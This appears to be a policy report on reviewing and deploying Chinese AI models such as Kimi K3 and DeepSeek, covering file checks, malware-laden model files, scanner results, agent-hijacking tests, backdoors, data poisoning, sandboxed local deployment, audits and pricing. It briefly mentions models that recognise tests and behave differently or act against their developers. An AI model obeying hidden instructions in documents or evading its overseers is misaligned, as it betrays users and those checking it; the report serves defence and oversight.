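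Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a more neutral version. Any model could enter the US market after passing tests for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and regulators could withdraw it if later testing revealed a flaw. China would have little basis to object to the principle, since it already requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to pass a government screening before offering a model to the Chinese public. The article also rejects distillation as grounds for a security ban. An American company that suspects theft of its intellectual property can take the case to the US International Trade Commission.

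Common standards would apply to American developers too, but the two proposals would test for different things. Remler's list includes jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". An American model that repeated the US government's positions would pass that last test, though a French ministry might want it to fail. The other proposal has no political test, so a model that denies the Tiananmen Square massacre could pass. Governments have to agree on which faults to test for before they can apply a common standard.

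### The seven steps of a full review

In a thorough review, reviewers first examine the model's files, much as they would other software. They then examine its behaviour and weights, and finally the company that made it.

| Step | Access it needs | What it can catch | Does it work without the maker's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the files and check signatures | The files, plus fingerprints or signatures from the maker | Impostors and altered copies | For open weights, if the maker has published something to compare |
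| Read the loading and serving code | Source code | Code that steals data or contacts outside servers | For open weights, yes; a host must show its own code |
| Scan for formats that can run code | Model files | Programs that start when someone loads the model | For open weights, yes |
| Check dependencies | A list of the other software the model needs | Known flaws and malicious packages | Usually, but the list may be missing |
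| Test behaviour | The ability to run the model | Agent hijacking, jailbreaks, insecure code, political slant | Yes, even through a hosted service |
| Examine the weights | The weights | Some hidden behaviour | For open weights, yes |
| Review training and security practices | Records, training data, premises and staff | Poisoned data, weak security, poor staff vetting | No |

Reviewers first compute each file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the agency's files later produce the same hashes, they are the same files that the reviewers examined. A digital signature also shows where a file came from. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature doesn't show that the contents are safe, because a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor.

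A case from May 2026 shows why a publisher's identity matters. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An impostor put a copy on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a nearly identical description. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its loader.py file fetched and ran a program that steals information from Windows machines. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, although HiddenLayer thought someone had probably inflated the number. A reviewer could have caught the fake by checking who published it. A rule against Chinese models would not have helped, since the fake posed as an American product.

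Reading loader.py would also have exposed the problem. Conventional code review works best at this step because the loading code is ordinary program text. Reviewers look for commands that open network connections, start other programs or read files that the model doesn't need. Kimi K2.5's public page includes the Python files that the "trust_remote_code" setting allows to run, so anyone can read them without Moonshot's permission.

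Some model files can run code even without a separate loader. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions on the user's machine, so a malicious file can run harmful code as soon as someone loads it. Formats such as SafeTensors avoid this by storing only the weights.

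A safer file format does not guarantee that a model is safe to load. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used software libraries for building and running models. They found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that their makers promoted as secure, and each flaw let a malicious file run code. Some affected the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library. The researchers also surveyed people who work with models and found that labels like "safe mode" led them to trust the settings.

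Flaws like these are the reason to check a model's dependencies, the other software packages it needs. Reviewers list each package and its version, then look them up in public databases of known flaws. A bill of materials would save them time, since the makers of many shared models don't declare what their models need. But this check would have missed the six flaws before Digregorio and colleagues discovered them.

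Next, reviewers run the model. To test for agent hijacking, they might ask it to summarise an inbox in which one message contains a hidden instruction to forward a password to an outside address. They repeat this with many tasks and instructions, and count how often the model follows the hidden instruction. To measure political slant, they ask about history and territory in several languages and compare the answers with an agreed account of the facts. They should also test practical tasks that mention political subjects, because a security company found that one DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when prompts touched on topics sensitive to Beijing, according to Remler's Just Security article.

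A clean result from a small test can mislead. If a model resists all of n independent hijacking attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A model that resisted 300 attempts might still obey one malicious instruction in a hundred, which is a poor rate for an agent that reads thousands of emails from strangers. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the attacks the model will face in use.

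Researchers have methods for searching a model's weights for backdoors, but they disagree about how reliable those methods are. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns organisations against building on Chinese models without independent verification, but verification would help with backdoors only if it could find what conventional code review misses.

The last step is to examine the developer. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) could guide a demanding inspection. It is designed to protect leading AI companies from the most capable foreign intelligence services, and builds on SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reviewers could check whether a company screens outside data for poisoned material, lets only tested and signed code run near the weights, requires two people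 to approve critical operations, and vets staff more strictly if they have more sensitive access. According to the draft, current methods of detecting poisoned data are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

A buyer would learn a lot about carelessness and theft from this kind of inspection, but less about state influence. Even if a Chinese company had already received a government demand, the secrecy duty in the National Intelligence Law might stop its staff from telling inspectors.

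### How well scanners catch malicious files

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it already scans every file for malware, checks inside pickle files for suspicious components and uses two outside scanning services. Kaggle, another large repository, does not publicly document similar scans of the models its users contribute.

The largest published counts are of scanner warnings. *4M Models Scanned* (Protect AI, 2025) reports that the security company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Researchers who look for working attacks find far fewer. The Next Web (2026) reported that JFrog, another security company, had found more than 100 models that could run arbitrary code. A suspicious file is also very different from a backdoor in the weights, though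 War on the Rocks used Protect AI's figures to argue that hidden triggers are a well-established problem.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, measured how well scanners perform. They examined 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three repositories between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. They described only two as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been experiments or demonstrations.

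Most scanners read a file without running it and check it against a list of dangerous functions. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which instead loads and runs the model in isolation and monitors its calls to the operating system. They compared it with four ordinary scanners on the 41 models and on an older collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Tool | Caught, of the 41 found on Hugging Face | Caught, of 84 malicious files in the collection | False alarms on 252 harmless files |
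|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models means little, because Ali and Case used it to find them. As a check, they ran the ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, but only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those. Security staff relying on the ordinary scanners would have had to investigate about 70 harmless models for every malicious one. ModelShield scored low on the older collection partly because 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when run, and most of these only printed text.

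Running the model takes longer but seems practical. ModelShield's median time was 12.3 seconds per model, compared with less than 2.5 seconds for each ordinary scanner. ModelShield only covers Linux, and it can miss an attack that waits for a certain date or a particular input. Ali and Case used machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, so testing a model with a trillion weights would require machines with much more. They recommend using both kinds of scanner.

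One of the real attacks should have been easy to spot. The model's page described a version of Qwen2 that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The file opened a connection that would have given an outsider control of the user's machine. The platform's scanners missed it for three days, during which it reached 108 downloads. Ali and Case continued scanning until August 19 and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, including two more real attacks. Three of the four real attacks were disguised as versions of well-known models, two of them American.

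These cases support checking every model's files carefully, including copies of trusted models. They provide little evidence about large Chinese developers, because none of the four attacks involved those developers' official releases.

### From voluntary guidance to a contract condition

A review has more influence when buyers require one. NIST can publish testing guidelines but cannot make them binding. Remler points to another NIST document, SP 800-171, which began as guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. Defence contractors must now follow it as a condition of their contracts.

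He thinks standards for AI models could develop the same way. Cloud companies and large businesses would adopt them first, to satisfy demanding customers and auditors, and federal purchasing rules would follow. Then a company selling a service that runs on Kimi would need test results to win a government contract. Few companies hosting such models could produce those results today. According to Remler's Just Security article, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model specifically, DeepSeek-R1, and it has since narrowed that claim. Amazon and Google have never made such a claim.

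Congress has begun something similar for the military. Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it uses, and these will become requirements in all relevant contracts (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The standards will cover tampering, supply-chain risks and incident reporting, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation. That advocacy group lobbied for the section and expects it to give suppliers a commercial reason to build safer products.

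*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team from across the department under its chief AI officer. The team must complete a standard framework for assessing models by June 1, 2027, covering performance, documentation, testing and security. The framework must include a way to use other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could rely on CAISI's tests of a model instead of repeating them. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028.

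A system is major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other departmental work, and is closely tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. An intelligence tool with 40 users would not qualify, however sensitive its files. The section doesn't distinguish between domestic and foreign models or specify what happens to a system that does badly. The Pentagon would also assess its own systems, with no duty to bring in an outside reviewer.

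Kraus doubts that the Pentagon will apply the framework as cautiously as Congress intended. The department's AI strategy treats "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, and it creates a board to remove whatever delays adoption. If the department puts speed first, it could satisfy section 1533 with fairly light tests.

### CAISI's role and budget

Most proposals for common testing in the United States give CAISI a central role. It can already test open-weight models from any country without asking the developer. NIST also announced in 2026 that the government would evaluate leading models before release (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*), though this presumably depends on developers handing them over. The proposed Great American AI Act would go further and have CAISI run a network of approved private auditors.

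Remler considers CAISI underfunded even for its current work, and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. The cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks is about 80 times that annual budget. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of testing, because a government that discovers a serious flaw late still has to pay for removal.

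Money would not solve every problem. While at the State Department, Remler saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) therefore recommends a 72-hour deadline for publishing a risk assessment after a Chinese model's release. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took days, so fast publication is possible. A three-day review could cover the files and a good set of behaviour tests, but not the developer's practices.

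### How much auditors can see

An "audit" can be anything from a few tests of a public chatbot to months of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. The levels apply to "frontier" models, meaning those no more than a year behind the best.

At Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At Level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company,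 and a government would want that assurance if it suspected a developer of helping a rival state.

Two American companies gave outsiders much deeper access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic began to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

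The following month, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

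OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. It also has the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's internal tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

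Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

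Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models and publish the results without the developer's approval. CAISI, for example, can run the complete weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own machines. But having the weights does not give testers the training data, internal records or interviews with staff. Remler says Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation, so outsiders have few company claims to check.

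Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. Serious problems can arise inside a company long before release, and many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo is mainly concerned with AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but the argument also applies to sabotage, because someone who inspects only the final weights cannot see who had access to the training data.

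Foreign reviewers might lose even the access they have now. The Wire China (2026), citing Reuters, reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, possibly by banning public release. Under such a ban, foreign reviewers would need the developer's help to examine the newest weights, though they might still be able to test a hosted version if China allowed one.

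### Independence, cost and repeated reviews

Critics doubt that a reviewer who needs a company's permission can act as a check on it. Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before METR's team moved in. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also considers its staff too small and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

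METR discloses its ties and the redactions, which answers part of this criticism because readers can at least discount its findings. But Anthropic could still end METR's access. Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Standard contract terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient reviewer. The proposal also calls for alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company pays the auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States.

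A government laboratory is independent of the developer but answers to its own government. CAISI is part of the same department that would issue an ICTS ban, so Beijing could dismiss a bad result as protectionism. Remler proposes testing jointly with allies, building on a network through which the United States and nine other governments already share methods. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests a neutral international agency that China would help design. Beijing would find that agency's results harder to dismiss, but American security agencies might be reluctant to share their best tests with it.

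The labor required limits how far anyone can take the deeper steps. Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months, or two person-years, to study one set of questions at one company. Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers. The same effort at each would take 14 person-years, assuming they all agreed, and few people have the necessary skills. The early steps take far less work. A sensible agency would scan and test every model it uses, and reserve the deeper steps for models that handle its most sensitive tasks.

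Reviewers also have to repeat their work when the product changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or its software and users find new ways to use it. They would attach conditions to every finding and withdraw it automatically once those conditions no longer held. Slow-changing matters such as company governance would get a thorough review at intervals, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

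The burden depends on how the agency gets the model. A downloaded copy stays the same until someone replaces it, so the agency can use the hashes to check whether its findings about the files still apply. It has to repeat the behaviour tests only when it changes the surrounding software or when attackers develop new techniques. A provider can change a hosted model overnight without telling the customer, so the agency needs to run automated tests constantly.

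When a new version arrives, reviewers can save time by reading only the changes to the code. But they must rerun all the behaviour tests on the new weights, because a little further training can alter a model's answers on almost any subject. An agency that cannot keep up could stay with an older version that has passed review, but it would miss the newer version's improvements, including any that made the model harder to hijack.

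## The third position: allow open-weight models and run them under local control

People who hold the third position would let governments and companies use a Chinese model if they run it on machines they control. The best-known advocate is NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he said in July 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He called it a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model opens a backdoor to Beijing. He argued that a company can modify the model and run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

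### The case for open weights

Model weights are only numbers, so they cannot transmit data by themselves. A local copy can send text to China only through the software around it, which the buyer chooses. Remler, who favours restrictions, concedes in Just Security that a model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China, and that Beijing cannot manipulate its programming interface. Running a model locally therefore removes most of the dangers that DHS described in its DeepSeek order. The Czech government's exception for locally run DeepSeek models follows the same reasoning.

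A buyer who has the weights can also retrain the model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Among other American users of Kimi, the AI developer Thinking Machines had K2.5 generate early training data for its own model, Inkling, and the delivery company DoorDash gives K2.6 its "lower-level work", according to Fortune (2026). Huang adds that outside researchers can inspect open models, expose their weaknesses and build defences. This helps most with faults that appear when the model runs.

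Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, makes a broader case for open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, including Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights let customers keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one provider and use cheaper models for routine work. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They admit that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

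Just Security points out that the letter doesn't mention China. Nearly all of the letter's arguments would also support using good American open-weight models, so the case for Chinese ones in particular depends on how much better or cheaper they are.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also opposes a ban, which he calls protectionist and ineffective, but doubts that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. That disagreement matters less to an agency deciding whether to run Kimi K3 than to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because attackers can already download Kimi K3.

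Forlini is sceptical of the signatories' motives. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and companies like Replit build products on other developers' models, so they benefit when those models are cheap. Huang says openly that free AI should be "great for chips". The signatories' opponents have interests too. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

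### What a sound local deployment involves

Suppose a ministry wants to use Kimi K3 to write software and search internal documents. The ministry first chooses one version. Staff download the files on a separate machine, check their hashes, scan them and put them in an internal store. The machines that run the model load it only from that store.

The sample commands on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* fetch the model by name without specifying a version, and one also fetches the latest release of the software that runs it. The example for Transformers, a common library, turns on "trust_remote_code", so it runs Moonshot's own Python files. The commands for two other programs, vLLM and SGLang, omit this setting, so the ministry may be able to avoid those files by using either program. Otherwise someone has to read the files and freeze their version too.

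Administrators then block all outgoing connections and reopen only those the work requires. The block should cover the look-ups that turn website names into network addresses, because malware can hide small amounts of data in them. A ministry that rents machines needs to check for itself that these blocks are in place. Microsoft advises customers who use models on its servers to turn off public access and connect privately, which controls who can reach the model. A separate setting controls what the surrounding software can reach. If K3 needs the web for research, its requests can go through a server that allows only approved sites, though an attacker might plant instructions on one of those sites.

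Permissions matter most when the model works as an agent. An agent that summarises an inbox needs to read messages but not send them. A coding agent can work on a temporary copy of a project, with no access to passwords and no right to publish the result. A person should approve anything that is hard to undo, such as deleting records. With these limits, an agent that tries to follow a hidden instruction to forward a password has no password and no means of sending one.

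Filters are separate programs that check the text going into and out of the model. For this ministry, they should check incoming documents for hidden instructions and answers for secrets. Ready-made filters often have other purposes. The default ones on Microsoft's hosted language models check for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Filters of that kind won't detect a weak password check in a program. Microsoft also offers a tool that detects jailbreaks. Customers can switch the default filters off, and those filters don't run when a customer uses the model through a different programming interface unless the customer adds them separately.

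The ministry should also log every prompt, every document the agent reads and every action it takes, and store the logs where the agent can't change them. If researchers later discover a trigger for a backdoor in K3, staff can search the logs for it. The logs will contain many sensitive questions in one place, so they need strong protection.

Finally, programmers should treat code from K3 like code from an unknown contractor, scanning it, testing it and having a person read it before it enters any product. Suppose the scanner misses 30 percent of security flaws and the human reader misses 40 percent. If they miss flaws independently, 12 percent get past both. The share would probably be higher for deliberate flaws, because a saboteur would design them to look harmless to both.

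| Measure | Threats it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and verified files | Malicious code, altered copies, loss of supply | The original weights may contain a backdoor, and the copy becomes outdated |
| No outgoing connections | Data reaching a foreign state, malicious code that contacts outside servers | Staff may pass on a document or program that carries data out |
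| Limited permissions | Agent hijacking, backdoors in agents | The agent can misuse the access it does have |
| Filters | Agent hijacking, jailbreaks, leaked secrets | Attackers find wording that gets through |
| Logging | Any misuse that leaves a record | Staff may discover the harm too late |
| Human review of code | Insecure code, backdoors in coding models | Reviewers miss subtle flaws, especially when there is a lot of code |

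These measures do little about political slant, because an analyst reading a summary may not notice what K3 left out. The ministry could compare K3's answers with another model's, avoid using K3 for political subjects, or try to retrain it.

The largest models are expensive to run this way. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Storing them would take more than eight processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and the calculations would need additional memory. Outlook Business reported that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways to run it on machines rented from Amazon. The renter then controls the model and its software but has to trust Amazon with the hardware.

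### Prices, performance and the cost of a ban

Some Chinese models are far cheaper than the leading American ones, though this is not always true of Moonshot's newest model. The table gives prices for hosted services. The July 2026 prices are from Fortune, and the October prices are from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

| Model | Developer's country | Price per million output tokens | Date |
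|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | China | $0.87 | July |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 | July |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15 | July |
| Fable | United States | $50 | July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | $10 | October |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | United States | $10 | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | $20 | October |

An office that generates 100 million tokens a month would pay $87 for DeepSeek V4, $1,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol, and $5,000 for Fable. These figures leave out the charge for the text users send in. They are comparable only if every model needs the same number of tokens to do a job, which is often untrue.

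Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot promised to release its weights by November 4. Willison reported that at its October launch it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also placed K3.1 Pro ahead of Meta's new Muse Wonder and the latest models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

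American open-weight models have been weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on the index, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6. The July and October scores are probably on different scales, because K2.6 would otherwise beat Fable 5.1. Nemotron has 550 billion weights, about half as many as K2.6 and a fifth as many as K3, so it should need less hardware.

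A ban would therefore affect some users much more than others. A company that rents Kimi K3.1 Pro could switch to GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price per token. A company that sorts millions of customer messages with DeepSeek V4 would pay over 11 times as much per token for GPT-6.1 Sol, though a smaller American model might reduce the difference. Users who need to run a model on their own offline machines would have the hardest time, because they can't download most of the best American models and would have to settle for a model like Nemotron.

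Losing access to Chinese models would affect many American developers. Chinese models have handled more than 30 percent of the tokens that US companies use through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, every week since February 8, 2026, with a high of 46 percent. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes these figures to CNBC. The figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, since OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and many large companies buy directly from a supplier. The article also quotes a Chinese analyst who expects the DeepSeek order to substantially raise costs for US agencies but gives no estimate.

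A ban might also raise prices for people who never use a Chinese model. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could put "some price pressure" on the market and that a ban would set "an awful precedent". The pricing claim is plausible, given that Moonshot charges half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, but nobody has shown how much American prices would rise without Chinese competition.

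### Who takes responsibility when a cloud company hosts the model

Few buyers can run a model as large as K3, so many will rent one from a cloud company. Amazon offers models from five Chinese developers, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) advertises their "significantly lower inference costs" (the costs of running them). The customer's text stays with an American company, but it's often unclear who has checked the model.

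Microsoft made an unusually strong statement when it began offering DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, it said the model had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including "extensive security reviews". Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. Microsoft included no results in the announcement, so customers could not tell whether the testers had looked for backdoors or only for offensive answers.

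Microsoft promises less about testing in its later documentation, though it may test as much as before. In an earlier version, it stated that the models it sells directly "have undergone rigorous evaluation", with extensive benchmarking. In a later version, it states only that it "has evaluated these models" and reviews them internally. For models from partners, the providers usually do the checking themselves.

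Microsoft sells at least two open-weight Chinese models directly, according to its catalogue pages *Kimi-K2.6* and *DeepSeek V3.2*, so its general statement about evaluation should apply to both. Just Security is therefore only partly right to count open-weight Chinese models among those that Microsoft does not sell directly and has not evaluated. However, the Kimi page gives customers little information. Its entries for safety evaluations and known limitations read "the provider has not supplied this information". Microsoft does warn on the page that K2.6 is more likely to produce text that its copyright filter would block, which suggests that someone tested for this. It also advises customers to carry out thorough evaluations of their own.

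Kimi K3 is in the same catalogue but on different terms. The American company Fireworks runs it, and Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* calls the service "a Non-Microsoft Product". Customer data leaves Microsoft's systems, and customers must judge whether this meets their legal obligations. An official who had approved K2.6 on Microsoft's servers might easily assume that K3 had the same protections.

Moonshot accepts no responsibility either, as its licence provides K3 "as is", without warranty, and excludes liability for damages. Microsoft reasonably requires customers to choose a suitable model and obey the law, but few of them can test a model with 2.8 trillion weights for hidden behaviour. A host has far more staff and computing power to do so.

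US officials have considered moving this burden to the hosts through an executive order that would make American companies guarantee the security of the Chinese models they host and accept liability if someone compromised them. The order did not go forward, ChinaTechNews reported, citing Axios. No host could honestly guarantee that a model contains no backdoor, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models, and the order would have worked much like a ban. A government could instead write narrower duties into its own contracts, requiring the host to identify the exact files it runs, publish its test results, give notice before changing the model and accept liability for failures in its own systems.

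### The limits of "open"

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its licence limits who can use it commercially. Willison notes that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source". Moonshot's 2025 licence for K2 only required very large products to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps that requirement for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and adds the one for hosting companies.

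The $20 million threshold for hosting companies applies to the total revenue of a company and its affiliates over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to AI. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, according to Interconnected. A hosting company over the threshold needs Moonshot's agreement before using K3 or a derivative "for any commercial purpose", not only for hosting.

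The licence exempts internal use, so a ministry that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement. It also exempts anyone who uses the model through Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners". But if a large cloud company built K3 into software for the ministry, the company would probably need Moonshot's permission, even if the software ran on a disconnected machine.

In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30 percent of their revenue from hosting K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. At K3's July price, Moonshot would receive up to $4.50 of the $15 a customer paid for a million output tokens. Hosts would also have to give Moonshot sales reports. A government customer should ask whether those reports would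 include only totals or also each customer's identity and usage.

The Chinese government may set limits of its own. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

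Under these rules, a foreign ministry could probably keep using a copy of K3 it already has. A Chinese company might need a licence to install an unpublished model on the ministry's servers, but the ministry could still use the same model on servers in China. The controls would therefore be lightest on remote use, which exposes the most data. It's unclear whether a model with K3's commercial conditions would count as open source and qualify for the simpler procedure. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

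## The fourth position: rely on trusted partners or build at home

Supporters of the fourth position first point to a shortage of specialists. Embedded reviews of the seven leading Chinese developers would take about 14 person-years of work. If ten governments shared that work, each would need less than a year and a half of one specialist's time, but most agencies that buy AI models employ nobody who could do it.

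Secret intelligence is an even better reason to cooperate. Suppose one government learns from an intercepted message that a developer has agreed to plant a backdoor. Testing might never reveal it, so other buyers may find out only if that government tells them. Supporters want allies to share warnings as well as tests, and to buy from companies in countries whose courts and security services they already rely on. But an ally can withdraw a product too, so many supporters want each country to keep some computers, models and experts of its own.

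### Joint testing and the Kimi K3 assessment

The main forum for joint testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They share evaluation methods and have run exercises in which several institutes tested the same models on the same tasks. No member is required to test a particular model, publish what it finds or restrict a product that does badly.

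The standing joint assessments that Remler proposes in Just Security could also include evaluation bodies from outside the network, such as those of India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan.

Britain and the United States showed in July 2026 how this could work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two governments' institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, so anyone waiting to download the model could read it first. UK AISI had never before published a separate assessment of a Chinese model.

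The institutes first used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how well a model can turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, into working attacks. A model earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3 never completed the last step, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

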